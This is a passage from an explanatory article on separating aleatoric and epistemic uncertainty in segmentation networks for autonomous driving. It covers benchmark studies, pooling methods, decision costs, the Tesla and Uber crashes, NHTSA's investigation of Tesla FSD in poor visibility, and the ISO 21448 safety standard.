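Such an addition would split a prediction of 0.9 for road into 0.6 for road and 0.3 for road 2. The same rule would work for every road pixel, in sunshine or fog. Real ambiguity depends on the image, and annotators disagree mostly along outlines and occasionally about whole objects. A map that matches the switched labels has reproduced a fixed probability, which is much easier than finding where people would disagree.

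The objection applies mainly to the aleatoric half of the test. The change from game images to photographs is a realistic example of unfamiliar input, and the ensemble's epistemic map detected it well. But the artificial ambiguity probably increased the epistemic map's advantage over total entropy (0.90 against 0.72), as the blurred spheres did in the simpler experiment.

### Nineteen combinations on medical images

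Christensen and colleagues tested the maps against real disagreement among experts, using three medical datasets with four or five expert annotations per image: lung scans, scans of tumours at the back of the nose, and photographs of the retina. For unfamiliar images, they used scans with added noise, blur or other distortions, and retina photographs from different cameras.

Christensen's group also combined aleatoric and epistemic methods, which *ValUES* had tested separately. The aleatoric methods were an ordinary softmax network, a stochastic segmentation network, a probabilistic U-Net and a diffusion model. The last two learn to generate several plausible segmentations of the same image. For the epistemic method, the group used an ensemble, dropout, one of two versions of SWAG, or nothing. SWAG saves a network's weights at several points late in training, fits a Gaussian distribution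 to them and draws new sets of weights from it. That makes 20 pairs, but a softmax network with no epistemic method gives only one prediction, which left 19.

They measured separation by comparing how well the two maps do at the same task:

$$\Delta = \frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}$$

Here $U_c$ is the score of the measure that should do best in theory, and $U_i$ is the alternative's score. If a lower score is better, as with calibration error, the sign is reversed. Δ is zero when the two measures do equally well and positive when the first does better. With the AUROC figures from the street scenes, Δ would be 0.19 for the ensemble and −0.18 for dropout. Christensen's group warn that Δ does not directly measure how much the two maps depend on each other, so they use it mainly to compare methods on the same data.

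For most combinations and tasks, the theoretically right measure did better than the alternative. The table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 19 across three tasks: detecting unfamiliar images, matching annotator disagreement and calibration. Each cell lists the performance rank first and the separation rank second.

| Combination | Lungs | Tumours | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with ensemble | 4.8 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 4.8 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
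| Diffusion with ensemble | 3.7 / 6.5 | 7.8 / 7.7 | 9.8 / 7.5 |
| Softmax with dropout | 10.5 / 9.9 | 4.3 / 8.4 | 5.4 / 10.2 |
| Softmax with SWAG | 9.3 / 8.3 | 5.3 / 7.9 | 8.4 / 12.3 |

The softmax ensemble had the best average rank for separation on all three datasets and the best rank for performance on two. It did well on every task but did not always come first. For example, a diffusion model with SWAG separated the measures better for calibration. Christensen's group conclude that an ensemble of ordinary softmax networks is sufficient unless a task requires a generative model. The ranks only compare the methods with each other, so the best separation among the 19 could still be poor.

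The two kinds of uncertainty remained partly entangled. If they were completely separate, only the choice of epistemic method should affect how well a combination detects unfamiliar images. Ensembles differed from the other epistemic methods, as expected, but among the rest, the results also depended on the aleatoric method, especially on lung scans.

Medical images can show whether an aleatoric map matches disagreement between experts, but they reveal less about streets, which contain many kinds of object. Christensen's group used images of 128 by 128 pixels, cropped around the region of interest, with only two or three classes. The group did not choose any of its unfamiliar images for containing an object outside those classes, like the tiger in the Cityscapes scene. On the lung scans, radiologists disagreed mainly about whether there was a nodule, which is more like disagreeing about whether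 there is a pedestrian in the distance than about where a kerb is.

One finding from lung scans probably does apply to roads. Larger nodules tend to have more total uncertainty, so a simple average over the image can make a large but ordinary nodule look unfamiliar. Dividing by the length of the outlines gave the best detection. A crowded street also has more outlines than an empty motorway, so without a similar correction, an image's total uncertainty may partly measure how crowded the scene is.

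### When a single network was enough

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, compared a single deterministic network with 38 ways of collecting several predictions for a road image. They tested Mask2Former with three backbones (the part of the network that extracts features) on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes. The extra predictions came from dropout, altered copies of the image, earlier video frames or a combination of these, with up to 20 per image. Smith and Ferrie did not test deep ensembles, which did best in the medical study.

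A single network was usually enough to find badly segmented images in panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects of the same class. The score for this task depends on both the number of errors and how well uncertainty ranks the images, so extra predictions that worsen the segmentation can cancel any benefit from a better uncertainty estimate. For example, adding more earlier frames made the score worse, probably because the program could not align them perfectly with the current image.

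Sampling helped more with calibration, where combining different sources of predictions improved some of the semantic segmentation results. Across all tasks, calibration error ranged from about 75% lower than a single network's to more than double it. The largest increases were in panoptic calibration error.

Sampling helped most clearly in detecting images with an added unknown object, where it fairly consistently brought improvements of more than 10%. Mutual information clearly did best of the 11 uncertainty measures on this task, as the theory predicts. For finding badly segmented images, the entropy of the averaged prediction did best in panoptic segmentation, while average entropy was roughly tied for best in semantic segmentation. The best measure therefore depended on the task, which is consistent with the lack of correlation between the two kinds of score in the BRAVO challenge.

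Two features of the experiment favour sampling. When several uncertainty measures applied to a method, Smith and Ferrie used the best one, and they could choose from 11 measures for methods that make several predictions but only six for a single network. Using earlier video frames also had an unrealistic advantage, because the unknown object appeared only in the current frame. A real animal on the road would usually appear in the preceding frames too, so the predictions would differ less between frames.

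Relative gains can also hide poor results. When Smith and Ferrie trained a network on one dataset and tested it on the other, failure detection and calibration became much worse, with or without sampling. They recommend starting with a single network for non-critical uses and testing any more complex method under the conditions it will run in.

### Why the two estimates move together

Part of the entanglement comes from the formulas. Average entropy and mutual information add up to a total with a fixed maximum, so a high average entropy leaves little room for mutual information. For example, if four models disagree about whether an unfamiliar object is a person or a piece of road equipment, blur that makes each model less confident can lower the mutual information, even though the object is just as unfamiliar.

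| Image | Probability of person | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Blurred | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Very blurred | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The object is equally unfamiliar in all three images, but the epistemic map becomes darker as the blur increases. This is defensible, because even a well-trained model might not recognise the object in the most blurred image. However, it means that a dark epistemic map in fog or at night is not evidence that the network has learned what is there. Wimmer and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether these two quantities are appropriate measures, and Christensen and colleagues cite the Wimmer group's work on the formulas as one explanation for entanglement.

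The two estimates can also rise together on unfamiliar images, as they did when Kendall and Gal trained a network on road scenes and tested it on indoor ones. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute this entanglement to errors in the estimates, which come from models trained on limited data.

Shared features make it harder to detect a lack of knowledge through disagreement. Christensen's group suggest that ensembles separate the uncertainties better than dropout or SWAG because their members train independently. With dropout or SWAG, variation that should appear as disagreement may end up in the average entropy instead. An ensemble whose members all start from the same pretrained network would probably also lose some variety.

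Another proposed cause is that networks are trained to minimise a loss on the labels. This loss rewards accurate class probabilities but includes no target for how unsure a network should be about them. Christensen's group cite theoretical work by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman on the problems this causes for epistemic estimates.

### Epistemic collapse

As networks grow, the members of an ensemble can start to agree even on images that none of them has learned to classify. This could happen if a large network behaves like an ensemble of many smaller ones and averages their answers internally. On the unfamiliar paving from the earlier example, four small models disagreed, with a mutual information of 0.637. If each large network averages 100 such models, its prediction will be close to 0.5. Four large networks will then nearly agree, with a mutual information of only about 0.005 and an average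 entropy close to 0.69. Nearly all of the uncertainty will appear in the aleatoric map, even though the paving is just as unfamiliar.

Christensen and colleagues found signs of collapse in their medical tests. In every combination with an epistemic method, the average epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar images was less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. This would also explain why total and average entropy gave similar results on the *ValUES* street scenes. A low ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty does not by itself prove collapse, because noisy or blurred scans can be ambiguous. All the networks had about 16 million parameters, so the researchers could not test whether larger networks agree more.

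Softmax models had a smaller epistemic share than the generative models, yet the softmax ensemble had the best ranks overall. A faint epistemic map can still help detect unfamiliar images well if it is slightly brighter on them than on familiar ones. Collapse does more harm when the size of the values matters, such as when adding the two parts to get a total. Christensen's group tried multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it, but this did not help. They consider Kirsch's proposal to extract independent smaller networks from a large one after training more promising.

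### Whether two categories are enough

Better networks would not settle what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities: randomness in the training labels, randomness in the test labels, the entropy a model would still have after unlimited data, and the average entropy of the current models.

The training labels and the test labels can have different entropies at the same pixel. Suppose the training annotators trace a kerb carelessly and label a pixel on its edge as road 60% of the time, while more careful annotators always label it road in the test set. The entropy of the training labels is 0.673 nats, and a flexible network trained on unlimited images like this would approach that value. The entropy of the test labels is zero. An aleatoric map that shows 0.673 is therefore correct if aleatoric uncertainty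 is defined by the training labels, but wrong if it is defined by the test labels.

"Epistemic" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean uncertainty about the model's parameters, the information the next label is expected to give about them, or the amount by which predictive entropy would fall after unlimited data. Bickford Smith's group compared mutual information with that fall in entropy in simple models where they could calculate both. The two could differ considerably when there was little training data, but the difference shrank as the data increased. Based on results from two earlier studies with small amounts of data, the group suggests that treating all of the uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate than relying on mutual information.

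They propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available choice. Suppose the loss is 1 for confusing road with pavement, 1 for braking for a person who is not there, and 100 for overlooking a person. A kerb pixel that is equally likely to be road or pavement has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever class is chosen. For a pixel with a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person, the expected loss is 10 for choosing road and 0.9 for choosing person. By this measure the second pixel is more uncertain than the kerb pixel, although its entropy is lower (0.325 compared with 0.693).

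*Subjective Risk Decomposition* builds on this criticism but includes the comparison with reality in the decomposition, as a bias term that measures how far the predictions are from an external reference. The decomposition also has terms for variance and entropy. If every model confidently mistakes an overturned boat for a car, those terms are low but the bias is high. A self-driving car has no such reference on the road, so it cannot calculate the bias as it drives.

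### The case for an imperfect split

An inaccurate estimate can still be useful for ranking. If mutual information is 0.02 on familiar roads and 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, it ranks them correctly even if more data would remove ten times as much uncertainty on each. This is enough to choose images for labelling or to flag unusual scenes, but not to state how much uncertainty more data would remove.

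Bickford Smith and colleagues found evidence for this in active learning. In their tests, using mutual information to choose which examples to label produced better models than using total entropy, even though mutual information tended to be the worse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information better estimates how much the model will learn from the next label.

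An imperfect split also helps more when there is time to act on it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that if an agent has to decide immediately, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant. When the source does matter, the method still has to rank cases correctly. The ensemble's epistemic map did so on the *ValUES* street scenes, but dropout's did not.

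## What a driving system can do with each map

To act on an uncertainty map, a car's software has to reduce about two million pixel values to a few numbers. It pools the values over an area such as an object or the road ahead, compares the result with a threshold, and passes it to the planner, the program that chooses the car's path and speed. If the pooling averages out the region that matters, the map is useless even if it ranks every pixel correctly.

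### Why a whole-image average hides a small object

A crate in the road might cover 40 by 40 pixels of a Cityscapes-sized image. In the example below, mutual information is 0.6 on the crate and 0.02 on the road around it, and it averages 0.05 over the whole scene without the crate.

| Area averaged | Without the crate | With the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (2.1 million pixels) | 0.0500 | 0.0504 |
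| Road the car is about to cover (60,000 pixels) | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Patch of 40 by 40 pixels on the crate | 0.020 | 0.600 |

The crate raises the average uncertainty of the whole image by less than 1%. A row of parked cars that adds 10,000 outline pixels with an uncertainty value of 0.3 would raise it nearly three times as much. Averaging over only the road ahead reveals the crate, and averaging over a small patch also gives its position, which the planner needs to steer around it.

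In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared ways of pooling uncertainty maps, produced mainly with Monte Carlo dropout, on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, including tissue slides, lung scans, crops and street scenes. In six of the ten tests, the whole-image average distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones little better than guessing. It was competitive on the street scenes, where the familiar images came from a game and the unfamiliar ones were Cityscapes photographs, because the whole scene had changed.

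Some of the alternatives they tested use the arrangement of the uncertain pixels as well as their values. For each pixel *i* with uncertainty $u_i$, a program examines the surrounding 3 by 3 window and computes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which is high if, for example, the window contains a sharp edge. The score is the share of all the uncertainty that lies in such places:

$$\mathrm{SMR} = \frac{\sum_i u_i w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

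Two maps with the same average can have very different scores. If three quarters of the uncertainty lies along sharp edges in one map and a quarter in the other, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. This measure worked especially well on the street scenes, where it separated real photographs from game images because the uncertainty was blurrier on the photographs.

No method was best in every case. For detecting unfamiliar images, the best methods included averaging uncertainty separately over each predicted class and a score that combined several measures. For finding badly segmented images, the best method averaged only the most uncertain pixels, and the number it averaged equaled the number of pixels the network had assigned to foreground classes.

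The street test did not isolate small unknown objects, so it is only indirect evidence about the crate. A class average could also miss the crate. If the network labelled it as road, its 1,600 pixels would be averaged with perhaps 700,000 others, raising the average for road from 0.020 to 0.021.

Averaging only the pixels above a threshold has a different flaw. Guarino and colleagues show that the score can fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain. With a threshold of 0.7 and pixels at 0.9, 0.65 and 0.65, only the first counts, so the score is 0.9. If each pixel's uncertainty rises by 0.1, all three count and the score falls to 0.83.

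The threshold that triggers an action must also suit the number of images a car processes. At ten images a second, one false alarm per thousand images amounts to 36 an hour. Requiring an alarm in three consecutive images would remove many of these, though fewer than if the errors were independent, because a shadow that triggers an alarm in one image will probably trigger another in the next. It would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

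### Passing the doubt on to the planner

A single alarm still discards most of what the network computed. McAllister, Gal and colleagues argue in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that every component of a driving system should accept uncertain inputs and pass its own uncertainty to the next component. They describe three layers in sequence. The perception layer identifies what is around the car, the prediction layer estimates how other road users will move, and the decision layer chooses what to do.

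In one example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path, but the perception layer fails to detect that it is in a turning lane with its indicator flashing. If the perception layer passes on only its most likely answer, the prediction layer receives no sign that the car may turn.

In an example with invented numbers, perception gives a probability of 0.3 that a car's indicator is flashing. Cars turn 90% of the time when indicating and 5% of the time when not. If perception passes on only "not flashing", the estimated chance of a turn is 5%, but if it passes on the probability, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31%, which is a good reason to slow down.

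The planner cannot do this calculation from an entropy map alone, because the map does not show which classes are in doubt. It needs the class probabilities, along with the epistemic map to show where those probabilities may be unreliable.

For moving objects, McAllister and colleagues suggest a map of the probability that each patch of ground is occupied. Each object would contribute according to how likely it is to exist and where it might be. For example, if a possible cyclist has a 40% chance of being real and is equally likely to be in any of four patches, it would add 0.1 to each.

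The paper bases its argument on a hypothetical case and reports no driving experiment. The researchers knew of no earlier work on feeding perception uncertainty into scene prediction, and they expected the computation to be very difficult in real time. They acknowledge that separate components are easier to test than a jointly trained system. Passing on probabilities helps only if they are well calibrated. If the 0.3 for the indicator should have been 0.01, the car will slow for many vehicles that never turn.

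### Matching the response to the cause

The table sets out what a car could do about each cause of doubt.

| Cause | Where it tends to appear | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ground hidden by a vehicle | Bird's-eye grid only | Slow down and move to get a better view |
| Glare or darkness | Aleatoric map, as a patch | Slow down and rely more on other sensors |
| Imprecise outlines | Aleatoric map, as a thin line | Keep a small margin, without braking |
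| Unfamiliar object | Epistemic map, if the models disagree | Slow down, steer round it or stop, then record it |
| Unfamiliar place | Epistemic map, over a wide area | Reduce speed or ask a person to take over, then record it |

#### Getting a view past an obstruction

McAllister and colleagues point out that decision theory can value an action, such as moving to get a better view, partly for what the car would learn from it.

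Moving slightly further out may improve the camera's view only a little, so the car also has to slow down. For example, suppose a car's camera passes 1.5 metres to the side of a parked van, and a child is standing one metre beyond the van's far end and one metre in from its roadside edge. The camera cannot see her until it is 1.5 metres short of the van's far end. If the car moves half a metre further out, the camera can see her from 2 metres short of that end. Allowing half a second to react and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car could stop before reaching her from about 12 km/h in the first case and about 14 km/h in the second.

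Stopping at a distance would not give the car that view. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) tested stopping at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Their program learned to drive by trial and error and estimated a range of possible outcomes for each action. They measured aleatoric uncertainty as the spread among the worst outcomes of the action the program was about to take. If this spread exceeded the 90th percentile of validation-set values, the car slowed to a stop.

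At three quarters of the maximum traffic, the car crossed successfully in 76.1% of trials with the stopping rule, compared with 73.5% for the best version without it. The standard deviations were about five percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. In the heaviest traffic, success rose from 60.7% to 67.2%, which is stronger evidence that the rule helps. Running out of time counted as a failure, so the car could not improve its score by waiting. However, in the lighter traffic, a version with a different epistemic measure reached 71.4% with the rule, below the 72.6% that one of its settings reached without it.

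This experiment used uncertainty about the outcome of an action and involved no pixel map. It shows that an uncertainty threshold can improve simulated driving, but not that uncertainty from a segmentation map would cross the threshold at the right moments.

#### Using another sensor in glare

Radar emits radio waves and measures their echoes, so it still works when sunlight saturates a camera. Lidar measures distance with laser light. It works in the dark, but fog and dust can scatter the beam. McAllister and colleagues recommend combining the sensors through Bayes' rule, which weights each reading according to how probable it would be with and without an obstacle.

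This requires the camera's uncertainty estimates to be accurate. If the network labels a glare patch as sky with a probability of 0.98, as in the earlier lorry example, the combined estimate will start with a high probability that nothing is there, and a radar echo may be too weak to reverse it. Software that recognises saturated pixels directly could give the camera less weight, even where the aleatoric map shows little uncertainty.

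#### Ignoring thin lines safely

A driving system does not need to respond to most boundary ridges. In a 2,048-pixel-wide image with a field of view of about 50 degrees, four pixels span roughly 2 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. McAllister and colleagues likewise want perception to be judged more by missed and falsely detected objects than by how precisely it outlines objects.

A filter that deletes every uncertain region less than five pixels wide could hide an obstacle until the car is too close to stop. An exhaust pipe 10 centimetres high spans fewer than five pixels until the car is within about 44 metres, but a car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 79 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Ridges caused by imprecise outlines belong mainly on the aleatoric map, so engineers could filter only that map and keep the small regions on the epistemic map.

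#### Stopping for the unfamiliar, and asking for help

When an unfamiliar object is already in front of the car, the car can give it room, slow down or stop, since more data would come too late to help. A car with a human driver can also alert the driver, and one without a driver could contact a remote operator, provided it can stay safe until someone answers.

In experiments by Abouelazm and colleagues, more expert help during training did not always produce a better driver. The program could follow a rule-based expert when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values. Without the expert, it succeeded in 67.0% of trials at the lighter traffic level, and following the expert for one step at a time hardly changed this. Success rose to 73.5% when the program followed the expert for five steps and then had to drive alone for at least five, with a limit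 on expert use of half the training. Raising the limit to three quarters cut success to 64.2%, which the researchers attribute to relying too much on the expert.

After the encounter, the car can save images for people to label, and the epistemic map is a better guide to which ones to save than total entropy. If a fleet selects images by total entropy, kerbs and distant outlines may fill the storage. Houlsby's method subtracts the average entropy to avoid favouring such inherently ambiguous cases. The car can do this selection after it has parked, so the time needed for 50 dropout passes, which rules them out at 50 km/h, is less of an obstacle.

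### Whether braking needs the cause

When a car must immediately either brake or drive on, the decision depends on the total probability of an obstacle, not on the source of the uncertainty. If that probability is high enough, the car should brake. For this decision, splitting the uncertainty into two maps only adds computation and another possible source of error, which is a serious objection to using both.

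Suppose firm braking has a loss of 5, to reflect the risk of a rear-end collision, and hitting an obstacle has a loss of 1,000. If the probability of an obstacle is *p*, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so braking is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.005. Four models might all give a probability of 0.02, or one might give 0.08 and the others zero. The average is 0.02 in both cases, so driving on has an expected loss of 20 and the car should brake whether or not the models disagree.

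The cause of the uncertainty matters once the car has a third option, such as slowing down while it checks the radar, which carries a penalty of 1. In the table, the radar returns an echo for 90% of obstacles hidden by glare and gives a false echo in 1% of cases with no obstacle. The unfamiliar object is a pale shape in plain view, either a wooden crate or a flat sheet of cardboard, and in this example the radar responds to both the same way.

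| Action | Expected cost, glare | Expected cost, unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 20 | 20 |
| Brake firmly at once | 5 | 5 |
| Ease off, check the radar, then decide | 3.1 | 6 |

In glare, a radar echo raises the probability of an obstacle from 0.02 to 0.65, so the car brakes. Without an echo, the probability falls to 0.002 and the car drives on. For the pale shape, the radar leaves the probability at 0.02 and the car has to brake anyway, so checking the radar only delays braking. The best action differs between the two cases even though the total uncertainty is the same.

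The result depends on which sensors the car has. A lidar could measure the crate's height, so checking the lidar might be worthwhile for the unfamiliar object too. A particular sensor is useful if it would change the planner's estimate, and the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is only a rough guide to whether it would.

The harm from misidentifying the cause of uncertainty depends on how the car responds. If the software wrongly attributes its uncertainty about the crate to glare but still brakes when the radar is inconclusive, the penalty is 6 instead of 5. The penalty rises to about 21 if the software treats the missing radar echo as proof that the road is clear. Because the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are entangled, and blur alone can darken the epistemic map, a safer design would use the total uncertainty to set the level of caution and the split only to choose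 how to reduce that uncertainty.

After the drive, the right remedy depends even more clearly on what caused the uncertainty. Labelling another thousand glare images will not recover what the camera failed to record. If the network is uncertain because it has not learned what a sheep looks like, adding a radar will not fix that.

### Two fatal crashes

McAllister and colleagues write that in the Tesla crash of May 2016, the perception software mistook a white trailer for bright sky and the error passed to motion planning. They describe the death as the first involving an assisted-driving system, and say the crash shows how an early labeling error can determine every later step. They do not report how confident the system was, so the crash does not show that an uncertainty map would have prevented the death.

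An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The crash is a clearer example of a system that discarded information about its uncertainty. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, that is more than 100 metres away. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path.

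Uber's software also delayed emergency braking for one second after it recognised the danger, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The person supervising the car had been looking at a phone. The changing labels should have been a reason to slow down, whichever class was right. McAllister's group uses the same reasoning to argue for passing uncertainty on. But the car had lidar and radar and tracked the pedestrian as an object, so the crash is not evidence about segmentation maps, and better use of uncertainty would have addressed only one of several failures.

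### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

The largest current investigation of this problem concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires a driver to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency was examining six more incidents that might be related.

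Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

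A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and react travels 69 metres at 100 km/h before braking, so a late alert is of little use.

Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes Tesla's public claim in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when the update had been released or which cars had it. It believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

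These findings show that a camera-based system can lose sight of the road without giving an adequate warning. They do not show which kind of uncertainty was high in any of the nine crashes, or that cars with radar would have avoided them all. NHTSA has not finished its analysis or published a crash rate. Nine known crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to calculate one without knowing how far those cars drove with FSD in poor visibility.

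NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, asks Tesla for much of what an engineer would need to judge an uncertainty threshold. It asks for the confidence value that triggers each alert, the numbers of true and false alarms, and the time between an obstruction coming into view and the system's response. It also asks how many training images showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

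In the letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real dangers. It asks why Tesla changed the colour of a degradation warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency also asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone, though the title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers had found.

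Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply but could request an extension. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The article reports a new crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash cannot yet be grouped with the other nine.

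### What is known about cars already on the road

Public evidence does not show whether Tesla computes separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. NHTSA asked for "the confidence value that triggers the alert", which suggests that the agency expects some form of confidence threshold, but a single visibility score for the whole image would fit that description. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

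The question is harder to answer for end-to-end driving models, which learn to convert sensor data into driving commands and need not produce a labelled image at any stage. McAllister and colleagues support this approach, arguing that a perception network trained alone may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the vehicle in front. Training the whole system together directs its capacity towards whatever affects the driving.

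They also recommend that an end-to-end system produce extra outputs for engineers to examine, namely segmentation, depth and motion estimates. Without these, the software can still measure disagreement between several proposed actions or, as in the junction experiment, the spread of expected outcomes. This may be closer to what matters for safety, but it does not show which part of the image causes the uncertainty, so an engineer would not know whether to add a radar or label more images of animals.

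Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of drivers in November 2026 and describes it as an upgrade of an "end-to-end driving network". In the release notes included in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, a figure without independent confirmation. The update also generates a live view of the car's surroundings for the driver. This view can't replace an uncertainty map, because a generative model can draw a sharp, plausible street where the camera recorded only glare.

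### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation. Examples are a camera dazzled by the sun and a network whose training images included no sheep. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error.

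The standard asks developers to classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers should reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Glare is a known hazard, and an aleatoric map could help establish when the cameras are no longer adequate. An epistemic map could help find unknown hazards by picking out unusual scenes from millions of kilometres of driving, although it would miss any on which the models confidently agree. ISO 21448 does not prescribe either map, so a manufacturer can make its safety case by other means.
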